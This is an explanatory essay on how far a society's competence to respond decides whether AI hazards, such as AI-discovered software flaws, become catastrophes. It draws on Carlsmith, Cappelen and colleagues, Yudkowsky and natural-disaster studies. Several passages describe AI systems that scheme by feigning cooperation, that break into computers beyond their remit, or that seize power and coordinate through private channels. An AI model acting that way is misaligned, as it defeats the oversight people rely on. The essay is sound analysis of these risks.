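# Civilizational competence: how far a society's ability to respond decides whether AI hazards become catastrophes

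## What it means for a society to respond well to a danger from AI

Civilizational competence is the range of versions of the AI problem that a civilization would get through without catastrophe. Like the older ideas of preparedness and resilience, which researchers developed in studying natural disasters and epidemics, it rests on the observation that the harm an event does depends partly on the society it strikes. Much AI safety research examines what AI systems can do and how developers can make them safe, while the study of civilizational competence examines the governments, companies, researchers and citizens who have to notice a danger from those systems and respond to it.

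Software is one example. Most large programs contain flaws, and some flaws let an outsider take over the computer running the program. Skilled people used to need weeks or months to find a deep flaw and write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw in an attack. In November 2026 the security company Calif gave this task to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber. According to The Standard's *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours* (2026), the model found a critical flaw in the programming language Java in one hour and wrote an exploit in two more, using less than US$200 of computing. Amateurs can also find serious flaws with AI. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he spent six hours with two free models and found a critical flaw in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

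Two imaginary countries, A and B, have the same population, income, servers and criminals. A model of this kind finds a flaw in the software that runs most of their websites, including those of hospitals. In A, the person who ran the model knows whom to tell. The programmers who maintain the software write a fix in private, the national cyber agency knows which hospitals and ministries need it, and technicians there install it on the day of release or disconnect the affected machines until they can. In B, the warning goes to an inbox that nobody reads. The ministry learns of the flaw from the news, and attackers break in while its lawyers are still arguing over who may order a hospital to disconnect. People in A lose a few days of online services, while in B thieves steal people's medical records and hospitals turn patients away.

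Real societies are mixtures of A and B. In August 2026 Calif and OpenAI independently reported critical flaws in PHP on the same day. The programming language is linked to nearly 70 per cent of websites, according to Krebs's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). Volunteers prepared a fix in confidence, but according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned release. France, the Netherlands and Belgium took government sites offline, including the Dutch digital identity service. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, before the leak. By the end of the month, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026), hackers with links to China had taken control of 25 servers in four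 countries, and 29.6 million online services still reported a version with the flaws.

The known damage was small for such far-reaching flaws. In the Hindustan Times article *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University considered this close to the best case because the people who found the flaws wanted to repair them and had two months to work, which he called "luck, not a system".

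### Hazards and conditions

A hazard is something that can do harm. Three kinds of AI hazard matter here, and a model that finds security flaws can give rise to any of them. Misuse is harm that somebody intends, as when a criminal uses the model to attack a bank. An accident is unintended harm from using AI, as when a hospital tests its own network with the model and the test shuts down the monitors on a ward. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two by intent. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers and users meant it to have. A misaligned model might break into computers that nobody told it to touch, and in the extreme case people would permanently lose control of it.

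A condition makes a hazard's effects worse or milder without doing the harm itself. Old software makes them worse. In late October 2026, about 24 million of the PHP services that disclosed their version ran version 8.1 or earlier. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the developers issued no finished update for these versions, only source code for a few of them. Variety among servers made the effects milder, because attackers had to adapt each intrusion to the target's configuration, which made attacks hard to carry out in bulk.

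The distinction matters because different people control each side. OpenAI decides who may use GPT-6 Cyber, but it doesn't control whether a town hall in Normandy still runs software from 2019.

### Problem profile and competence profile

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a related distinction in his essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025), as part of a general account of how a civilization succeeds or fails with AI. One side of this distinction is the problem profile, the set of technical facts that determine how hard the AI problem is. People cannot change these facts and do not fully know them. They include which training methods produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they feign cooperation while pursuing their own goals, and how much performance developers would give up by keeping an AI system's reasoning readable to humans.

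A civilization's competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid failure. Carlsmith counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. In "victory", people keep control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits. Carlsmith focuses on loss of control but notes that the model extends to other risks that grow with AI capabilities. Misuse and accidents fit the model fairly well.

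To get the chance of avoiding failure, he multiplies the probability of facing each problem profile by the probability of coming through it, and adds up the products. The chance of failure is the complement. With F for failure and pᵢ for each possible problem profile:

P(F) = Σᵢ P(pᵢ) × P(F | pᵢ)

P(pᵢ) describes the problem, while P(F | pᵢ), the chance of failing on that problem once it arises, describes the civilization. Some invented numbers for countries A and B, each treated as a whole civilization, illustrate the calculation.

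| Version of the problem | Chance of facing it | Chance that A fails on it | Chance that B fails on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A's total chance of failure is 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.14, or 17.5 per cent. B's is 0.025 + 0.18 + 0.19, or 39.5 per cent. Of the 22 percentage points between them, 15 come from the middle row, where the problem is mild enough for a good response to solve but too hard for a poor one.

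Carlsmith grants that ranking problems from easy to hard is a simplification. A strategy that works on one version of the problem may be of little use on another, so a civilization could be well prepared for one and helpless against another of equal difficulty. He also argues, though not everyone in the field agrees, that the aim should be to raise competence where extra effort helps most, rather than to guarantee safety however the technical facts turn out. Anyone determined to be safe even if a breakthrough let anyone with an old iPhone build a hostile superintelligence might end up advocating a highly coercive world government. Still, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he wants work on those cases too.

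### What competence consists of

Carlsmith analyzes competence by comparing a developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI that the developer has built or released so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI that it could build or release safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" affect how well this can be done.

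Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that society can handle safely. It includes better control over what AI systems are motivated to do, limits on what they could do if they went wrong, and hardening of the outside world, for example by repairing software before the public gets access to a model that can find its flaws. Risk evaluation establishes where the capability frontier and the safe limit lie, for example by testing before release whether a model can write a working exploit. It also forecasts where the next system will fall. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect development when the next step would exceed the safe limit. A developer exercises it by delaying a model or giving it only to vetted defenders, and a government by enforcing a rule that requires developers to do so.

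He compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime safely (safety progress), a weak torch shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers can stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). Being strong in one factor does not make up for lacking another, since explorers with an excellent heat lamp but no torch will still step in the slime.

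Many developers are building AI at once, and one may be careful and well informed while a rival is neither. Each may take greater risks for fear that the other will gain power or market share. Carlsmith therefore defines the three factors for a civilization to include everything, individual and collective, that determines how each developer behaves, such as published safety research, shared tests, agreements and enforcement.

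The three factors depend on backdrop capacity, meaning the general strengths of a civilization that aren't specific to AI, such as wealth, education, trustworthy institutions, good public reasoning and the ability to coordinate. The PHP repair drew on this capacity. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) describes two months of joint work by volunteer programmers, competing companies and government agencies, which would have been hard to arrange among people who weren't used to trusting one another.

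### The capacities of a particular country

Carlsmith's terms suit a whole civilization, but more familiar concepts are easier to observe in a single country. Response capacity, the broadest of these, is a society's ability to notice a hazard, decide on measures, carry them out and limit the damage.

State capacity is the government's share of a society's ability to respond. It consists of the ability to raise revenue and deliver public goods, including enforced rules. Researchers gauge it by such things as tax revenue as a share of national income, control of territory and the impartiality of public services. For example, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that British departments found more than 400 flaws in their own systems in 2026 by using frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to test them. A government without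 skilled staff could have bought access to the same models and done little with the results.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for measuring countries' readiness for AI risks, uses three further concepts. One is vulnerability, which means the background conditions that make a society more likely to be harmed by a given shock. (In computer security the word means a flaw in a program, but here it always refers to a society.) South Korea was unusually vulnerable to the Java flaw of November 2026 because Java accounts for 53 per cent of programming language use there, against a world average of 30 per cent, according to a survey cited in Hindustan Times' *US, South Korea issue urgent advisories*. The president's office called an emergency meeting and the science ministry urged institutions to install the update, so a highly vulnerable society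 can still respond promptly.

Coping capacity consists of the resources and systems that absorb a shock and support recovery just after it, such as the ability to install a patch in a hurry. On 21 October the internet company Cloudflare switched on filters against the PHP attacks for the sites it protects, which gave operators who had yet to install the fix more time to do so. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change policies and systems over years so that later shocks do less harm, for example by retiring software that nobody maintains. Many organisations had adapted badly, since the most common PHP version on the internet in October 2026 had received its last regular update about four years before.

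Gandhi and colleagues concede that vulnerability and coping capacity can overlap, since a weak hospital system is both a background condition and a lack of resources in an emergency. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing, but dropped the idea because it would be hard to measure.

Collective epistemics are the processes by which a society gathers evidence, weighs it and reaches shared beliefs it can act on. The PHP case strained these processes. Two days after the fix, Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. The security team Unit 42 announced that attackers had used the flaws against a European government, then withdrew the claim because it could not establish how they had got in. In November, people suspected AI when Microsoft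 products failed, banks had interruptions and flights were grounded across the United States. Volz and Freedman reported in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that the explanations so far looked fairly harmless. If the public blames AI for every outage, it will misdirect its effort and may stop listening to warnings before a real attack comes.

### Intentions, wealth and speed

People can respond to a danger from AI with good intentions and still fail to remove it. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), researchers at the security company Forescout used widely available models to confirm 99 flaws in the networking software of industrial, medical and other devices. They reported dozens of the new ones to the people responsible, but some of the products had no manufacturer left to repair them. Those products would stay open to attack even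 if everyone involved behaved well.

Wealth helps a society respond to a danger, but it has to reach the places where the work has to be done. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), published nearly a week after the fix, gives figures from the scanning company Censys. Among services that disclosed their version, 10.3 million in the United States were still exposed and 3.2 million were safe, so about 76 per cent were exposed, compared with about 74 per cent worldwide. The comparison is rough because most services hide their version, some suppliers install fixes without changing the version number, and the United States, Germany and France together account for half of the exposed services in the world total. Still, one of the richest countries had no visible lead in a task that mostly required somebody to install an update.

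The speed of a response matters less than whether each measure comes early enough to work and whether people keep at it. The slowest part of the PHP response, the delay in publishing the details, was also among the soundest. If Calif and OpenAI had published in August, attackers would have had the details two months before anyone had a fix. The fastest part was disconnecting government sites, which protected them but cut citizens off, and in Belgium the national cyber centre had recorded no attacks on the country's sites. Operators then updated some 4.3 million services on each of the two days after the release, but the pace fell sharply after that.

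A good response therefore involves four tasks: recognising the danger, deciding on measures in time, getting the right actors to carry them out, and limiting the damage from whatever gets through. In the PHP case, the danger was recognised early and the decision to prepare a fix held for two months. The third task, which fell to the operators of tens of millions of separate services, went worst. Each of the first three tasks after recognition depends on the one before it. If each of the three has a 90% chance of success once any earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all three succeed is only about 73%. Limiting the damage is partly independent of them, since a hospital with spare power and offline copies of its records copes better even with an attack that nobody foresaw.

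## How much of the outcome depends on the hazard and how much on the response

The hazard and the response act together, so the outcome can't be divided into a percentage due to each. A society's competence matters most when the problem is moderately difficult.

The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of catastrophe for civilizations of low and high competence facing three versions of the AI problem.

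| Version of the problem | Low competence | High competence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Middling | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Hard | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

If the three versions are equally likely, the overall risk is 53.3% with low competence and 35.3% with high competence. The middling version accounts for 15 of the 18 percentage points of difference.

A civilization of low competence that met the middling problem had a 60% risk, while a highly competent one that met the easy problem had a 1% risk. How much of this 59-point gap is due to competence depends on whether we change the problem or the competence first, and either order is correct. If we first give the less competent civilization the easy problem, its risk falls from 60% to 2%, and competence accounts for only the remaining point. If we first make it highly competent, its risk falls from 60%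 to 15%, and competence accounts for 45 points.

### Splitting the variance

Statisticians can avoid choosing an order by splitting the variance, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. They attribute one part to each cause and another to interaction, where the effect of one cause depends on the other.

If low and high competence are equally likely, and so are the three versions of the problem, the table's rows average 1.5%, 37.5% and 94%, and its columns average 53.3% and 35.3%. The hazard then accounts for 89% of the variance (about 1,450 squared percentage points), competence for 5% (81) and the interaction between them for 6% (93).

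These shares change when the odds change, even if every number in the original table stays the same.

| Assumed odds | Hazard | Competence | Interaction | Risk removed by high competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions equally likely, competence levels equally likely | 89% | 5% | 6% | 18 points |
| Middling version 80% likely, the others 10% each, competence levels equally likely | 52% | 40% | 8% | 36.9 points |
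| Versions equally likely, low competence 90% likely | 96% | 2% | 2% | 18 points |

Competence has a smaller share in the bottom row than in the top row only because there is less doubt about how competent the civilization is. Raising its competence would still lower the risk by 18 points. The share therefore reflects how uncertain we are about competence, and is a poor guide to how much raising it would help.

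Geneticists face this problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that this share depends on which genotypes and environments occur in the population sampled. If every plant in a field has the same soil, soil explains none of the differences in height, though all the plants would die without it. Biologists can sample a population, and researchers on natural disasters can compare many countries. With advanced AI there is one civilization and one problem, so the hazard and the response vary only in people's beliefs about them.

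*Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* goes further and denies that, in genetics and development, anyone can truly divide variation among causes. This is plainly right for the interaction part, which belongs to both causes at once. But the split is still useful. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* points out that a doctor who knows how cholesterol blocks arteries still knows little about how much cholesterol contributes to differences in heart disease between people. To learn that, researchers have to study variation. A forecaster can use the split in the AI example. With even odds, finding out how hard the problem is would on average remove 89% of the variance in the forecast, while finding out how competent the civilization is would remove 5%.

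Someone who wants to lower the risk needs to know how much a given effort would reduce it. Rainfall may explain most of the variation in a farmer's harvests, but a farmer who can't make it rain can still dig an irrigation ditch. If Carlsmith is right that nobody can change the problem profile, competence could account for less of the outcome than the hazard does and still be the only factor that anyone can change.

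### Four ways to survive

How much conduct matters also depends on how humanity survives. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, and the paper describes four "survival stories" in which one of them fails. It looks ahead a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

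In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. This story requires the least of society, because nobody has to recognise the danger or agree on anything. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will happen. AI systems may help to build better ones, and millions of systems with only human-level ability might be dangerous enough if they were put in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. Even a technical plateau depends partly on what people do, since research needs money, talent and suitable norms. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues allow that if AI research stalled for lack of funding, the plateau could be called either technical or cultural.

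A cultural plateau is a ban on research that would make AI more powerful, and it depends almost entirely on what people do. Decision-makers must be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous and that the danger outweighs the benefits. They then have to coordinate, even though each would gain from continuing and would bear only part of the risk. They also need a line they can enforce. A ban on anything beyond current systems would have a fuzzy boundary, while a ban on all machine learning would be clearer but far more costly. Controls on the scarce chips used to train large models might make a narrower ban workable. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that no past accident has restrained a technology for nearly that long.

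In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. They could simply be indifferent to people, for instance if they cared only about mathematics. This story depends partly on technical facts, such as how reliably training produces the intended goals, and partly on what people choose to train for. Companies want AI workers that will advance one firm's interests against another's. If a superintelligent system lost interest in humans and left the planet, developers would try again to build one they could use. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that treating AI systems well, and perhaps giving them rights, could make peaceful coexistence more likely.

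In the oversight story, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. This depends partly on technical facts, such as how easy an AI system's plans are to read, but it also requires people to oversee such systems well for as long as they exist. Every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a regulation or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% a year and each year were independent, the risk over a thousand years would be 63%. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to help with safety, but they also expect periods when the available safeguards are inadequate for a new capability.

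To estimate the chance of destruction, the philosophers multiply the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the result is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times the 0.01% that a strong optimist gets by giving each 90%. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold.) The philosophers reject the strong optimist's view as unreasonable, given the difficulties of each story, and put the chance of destruction at 5% or more. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity would need to give alignment and oversight together more than 75% to get below 5%.

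The same multiplication limits how much society's response can change the risk. If the chance of a technical plateau is 90%, the response can change the risk by at most 10 percentage points. If the chance is 10%, the limit is 90 points. People who disagree about how much the response matters may therefore be disagreeing about how far AI can advance.

### Careless civilizations and dangerous systems

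The worked example assumes that hazard and competence are independent, so civilizations of low and high competence face the same odds of an easy or a hard problem. This is reasonable under Carlsmith's definition of the problem profile, because whether a given training method leads AI systems to scheme doesn't depend on who uses it. But developers choose the method, and a careless civilization may choose one it has reason to distrust. It may also build powerful systems sooner, or connect them to more of its weapons and power stations. If "hazard" means the systems a civilization builds, careless civilizations may face worse hazards and also handle them worse.

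Suppose the less competent civilization has a 20% chance of facing the easy version, 30% the middling and 50% the hard, while the more competent one has 50%, 30% and 20%. Their risks become 67.4% and 23%, so the gap grows from 18 points to about 44. If both faced the average of these odds, the gap would be about 17 points. The remaining 28 or so arise because each civilization's conduct affects the hazard it faces. Anyone who assumed that the hazard was independent of competence would attribute those points to the hazard, although better conduct could have removed them.

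Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), offers a reason to expect such a link. He argues that good engineers know which projects are beyond them, and that nobody with that judgment would try to build superintelligence with present methods. If he is right, AI companies are run by people selected for failing to see the danger. He gives little evidence for this, and one commenter on the essay suggested instead that the executives see the danger but have strong incentives to carry on. Under either explanation, the most dangerous work would be done by people poorly placed to stop it, but warnings would help only if those people didn't already see the danger.

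A more competent civilization could instead be likelier to face the hard version, because the wealth, education and scientific skill that help it respond also help it build powerful AI early. If the odds in the last example are swapped to reflect this, its risk is 49.7%, against 38.6% for the less competent civilization. Carlsmith would say that the first civilization lacked part of competence, since he counts the ability to hold back as one of its components. Measures of wealth or technical skill alone would not capture that ability.

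The survival stories may also be linked. Cappelen and colleagues call the difficulties facing each story structurally independent, though they grant that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. Their formula allows for links because it uses each story's chance of success given that the earlier ones have failed, but this is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Suppose a society is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a ban and oversight each have an 80% chance of success in a careful society and a 20% chance in a careless one. Each measure then works half the time overall, so if the two were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. They actually both fail 34% of the time, because a society where a ban fails is more likely to be careless, and so more likely to fail at oversight too.

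One safeguard's success can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing a disaster has obvious benefits and any single disaster may do little to bring about a ban. But the example shows that improving one safeguard may lower the total risk by less than multiplying the safeguards' chances of failure would suggest.

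### Without a second attempt

Societies often respond badly to a new danger, learn from the damage and do better the next time. The worked table shows how much a second attempt can help. Suppose a civilization has low competence at first, survives its first failure and is highly competent on its second attempt. Catastrophe then requires two failures, so the risk on the middling problem is 60% of 15%, or 9%. If the three versions are equally likely, the overall risk is 32.4%, which is lower than the 35.3% for a civilization that is highly competent from the start but has only one attempt.

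Yudkowsky argues that humanity will have only one attempt with superintelligence, because a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again. Having a way to correct mistakes does not remove this difficulty, because a mistake may disable the means of correcting it. In 1982, NASA engineers sent a software update to protect the ageing battery of Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions to repair it.

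Tests done beforehand may also miss the conditions that matter. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground could have reproduced those eleven months exactly. Yudkowsky sees the same problem in experiments on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. He compares them to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a system that could kill everyone would be in a different position and might behave differently.

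Yudkowsky's critics expect researchers to learn more from weaker systems than he does. Commenters on his 2026 essay quote replies to his earlier list of dangers, *AGI Ruin* (2022). In these replies, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected trial and error to teach researchers a great deal. Sam Marks, another AI researcher, thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that experiments are informative but doubts that they will teach enough. Even *AGI Ruin* does not claim that any of its difficulties would defeat human science given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he thinks researchers will have to rely on immature methods in an attempt that they cannot repeat. The two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still hold for strong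 ones, and analogies with space probes can't settle that.

Having only one attempt does not make failure likely. As a commenter noted, a war gives each side one chance, and one of them often wins. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If it contained a deadly poison, the drinker would never learn from the mistake, but poison is too unlikely to worry about. People have also managed some very difficult things at the first attempt, including the moon landing, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith thinks the worry about AI depends on whether such practice is possible.

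Carlsmith also argues that society has some influence over whether it ever faces such an attempt. He thinks the danger begins when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, because human survival then depends on the systems' motives. He thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever having this power, by keeping power widely distributed and improving defences. Preventing a group of systems from having it jointly would be harder, because people may need AI to defend against AI. For instance, only a superintelligent security system might be able to stop a superintelligent hacker. People could still try to prevent the systems from coordinating, for example by denying them private communication channels.

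That would not help if many systems seized power at about the same time without agreeing to, perhaps because a war had weakened everyone's defences. If the same attempts were spread over years, people would have more time to notice each one and recover before the next.

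## Institutional quality and deaths from natural disasters

Natural disasters offer many cases to compare, unlike advanced AI. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti, and the following month one of magnitude 8.8 struck Chile. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much as the Haitian one. Yet about 550 people died in Chile and 300,000 in Haiti, according to the Australian news site Crikey.

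Researchers dispute the Haitian death toll. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, found estimates ranging from fewer than 85,000 to 300,000 in original sources such as government reports. They judged the lower figure, from an investigative count, probably accurate and the higher one an unsubstantiated guess. Even at 85,000, Haiti lost about 150 times as many people as Chile. Location explains part of the gap, since the Haitian earthquake struck close to a crowded capital and the Chilean one began off the coast. But New Zealand also had a magnitude 7 earthquake in 2010, and nobody died.

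Haiti was also far poorer than Chile or New Zealand, so these cases can't show how much of the difference came from institutions. Researchers need data from many disasters in many countries to estimate that.

### Income, democracy and the death toll

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Richer nations had as many natural disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and nations with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Kahn measured institutions by scores that included the rule of law, the quality of regulation and control of corruption.

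According to Crikey, which quotes the published article, 14 major earthquakes in India killed 32,117 people during those years, while 18 in the United States killed 143. Kahn also estimated that a nation of 100 million people would have 764 fewer deaths from natural disasters a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000.

### Comparing disasters of similar severity

Comparing death tolls without accounting for the severity of each disaster can make a country that happened to have weak storms look well governed. Some later researchers therefore measured severity directly. Tennant (2019), in *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, assembled data on more than a thousand tropical cyclones between 1979 and 2016 and estimated how many people each one exposed to strong wind and heavy rain. After adjusting for this exposure, she found fewer deaths in countries with more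 effective governments. She also found more deaths when a storm mainly struck people who were already worse off.

In the Philippines, Tennant found a robust link between local poverty and cyclone deaths once she allowed for exposure to wind and rain. Cyclones there mostly strike the wealthier regions, so a simple comparison of death tolls could suggest that poverty does little harm. She also looked for firmer evidence of cause and effect in a development programme whose recipients were chosen at random, which removes most other explanations for a difference. However, a few extreme storms dominated the results and left the estimates too imprecise to be useful.

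Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, tested whether political conditions help predict deaths from floods, using 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. They began with a model that predicted deaths from each flood's severity and duration, the number of people exposed, the terrain, local living standards and a few other factors. Then they added political measures one at a time to see which improved the predictions. Armed conflict had the strongest link with deaths. Accountable government, effective administration and the rule of law were also associated with fewer deaths, but they made only a modest difference to the predictions for a typical flood. They made more difference to the predictions of the worst plausible outcomes.

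The researchers fitted the models to floods up to 2014 and tested them on those from 2015 to 2018. This was a hard test, because the later floods killed on average only a tenth as many people. The models that included conflict or government effectiveness did best, though the differences among the political measures other than conflict were small and uncertain. Countries with honest courts also tend to have capable officials, so we can't tell precisely from the data which of these saves lives.

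*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) also models what would happen if every country had New Zealand's levels of democracy, institutional quality and peace. Predicted deaths fall by nearly half. The paper rightly advises caution with this figure. The figure includes the effect of ending wars, which takes much more than administrative reform, and a model that predicts deaths well may still be wrong about what would happen if a country changed its politics.

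### Corruption and collapsing buildings

Many earthquake victims die when buildings collapse on them. Ambraseys and Bilham reported that collapsing dwellings had killed an average of 18,300 people a year since 1980. Engineers know how to build houses that stay up, but each stage of construction hides the one before it. Once a builder has poured the concrete and painted the wall, a buyer can't see whether there is enough steel inside. An inspector can check the steel before the concrete is poured, but the builder can bribe the inspector.

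The poorest countries are often also the most corrupt, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of poverty and corruption on earthquake deaths. Ambraseys and Bilham used a yearly index of perceived corruption to calculate how corrupt countries typically are at each level of income. About 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 occurred in countries that were more corrupt than was typical for their income.

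This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were at risk. If 80% of the people living in weak buildings near active faults were in unusually corrupt countries, then 83% of the deaths would be about what we would expect even if corruption had no effect. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that the pattern does not cleanly separate corruption from poverty and that their figures have "no predictive value". They also had to assume that corruption before 1995, when the index began, resembled corruption afterwards. This matters because a building's strength depends on how honest people were when they built it, perhaps decades before the earthquake.

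In *Corruption Kills*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Cevik and Jalles (2023) tested the link between corruption and deaths from all kinds of natural disaster. Their data covered 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, but gaps left 88 to 117 in the main calculations. They compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a position on a fault line. Deaths per head rose with corruption, even after they allowed for income, hospital beds and the share of people living in cities. Income had no statistically significant effect of its own.

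Cevik and Jalles claim that going from the least to the most corrupt country multiplies deaths by six, but their main results don't support this and imply an increase of only about 13%. They measure corruption on a scale from 0 to 6, and each extra point raises the logarithm of the death rate by about 0.02, so six points raise it by about 0.12. Their method may understate the true effect, because they capped the most extreme death rates to keep a few catastrophes from dominating the results, and those catastrophes account for a large share of all deaths.

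Their estimates of corruption's effect are also close for the two groups of countries, at 0.027 for emerging economies and 0.019 for advanced ones. They report a contrast because only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough for the true effects to be equal. The results therefore do not show that rich countries are immune to the effect of corruption.

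### Democracy with and without a working administration

Elections and a free press give politicians a reason to protect people, but a government also needs officials who can do the work. Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, argue that each depends on the other. They scored 125 countries from 0 to 10 on democracy and, separately, on institutional quality, which covers corruption, law and order, and the bureaucracy. The democracy score includes how equally people share power and public services.

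The outcome they studied was the average number of people affected by each disaster, meaning those who urgently needed help such as food, shelter or medical care. If Q is the score for institutional quality, their estimate for the effect of one extra point of democracy on the logarithm of this number is:

0.471 − 0.106 × Q

For a country with very good institutions (Q = 9), the result is about −0.48, so one more point of democracy goes with about 38% fewer people affected. For a country with very poor ones (Q = 2), it is about +0.26, or 30% more. The effect changes sign at a Q of about 4.4, but the evidence is clear only towards the ends of the scale. Democracy goes with fewer people affected at scores of 6 (roughly Poland's level) and above, and with more at scores below 3 (roughly Bangladesh's level).

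Ahlbom and Povitkina suggest that autocrats may organise strong emergency help to protect their legitimacy, as the Chinese government did after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, while a weak democracy may lack the means to do so. This does not explain why, among the least democratic countries in their data, those with better institutions had more people affected. Capable officials may count victims more thoroughly and reach more of those who need help, which would raise the recorded number without any extra suffering. Deaths are harder to miss, so a study of deaths might produce a different result.

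The pattern also appears only in comparisons between countries. When Ahlbom and Povitkina followed the same countries over time, changes in democracy or institutional quality had no significant effect. They point out that both change slowly and that shelters and roads remain after a government falls, so even a real effect would be hard to see over a few decades. But the differences between countries could come from something else that well-governed democracies share.

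### A replication and the missing disasters

Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*, raise a more serious doubt. They re-examined an influential 2007 article in which the economists Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore linked the number of deaths in a disaster to income, schooling, openness to trade, the financial sector and the size of government. Mercer and Reed exactly reproduced the published results, in which a country with twice the income had about 10% fewer deaths per disaster, other things being equal.

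The link between income and deaths was no longer statistically significant once the figures for schooling and government size were revised. Mercer and Reed then allowed for worldwide improvements over time, lasting differences between countries and the influence of a few enormous disasters. In these tests, none of the five features of development had a significant link with deaths. Richer countries did consistently have smaller economic losses relative to the size of their economies. Mercer and Reed suggest, but did not test, that the number of deaths may depend mostly on how severe a disaster is, and that foreign aid may make up for a poor country's lack of medical care, while only wealth pays for solid infrastructure.

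One of the strictest tests in Mercer and Reed's replication compares each country with itself over time and removes trends that all countries share. It estimates that doubling income reduces deaths per disaster by about 7%, but the margin of error runs from about 28% fewer deaths to 19% more. Income was significant in most versions that removed only the shared trends or only the lasting differences between countries. Removing both leaves little variation to learn from, so the insignificant result could reflect weak data. Mercer and Reed conclude that the link between income and deaths is fragile, which is fair, but their results don't show that income has no effect. They also did not test corruption or the competence of officials, so the replication is weaker evidence about institutions than about wealth.

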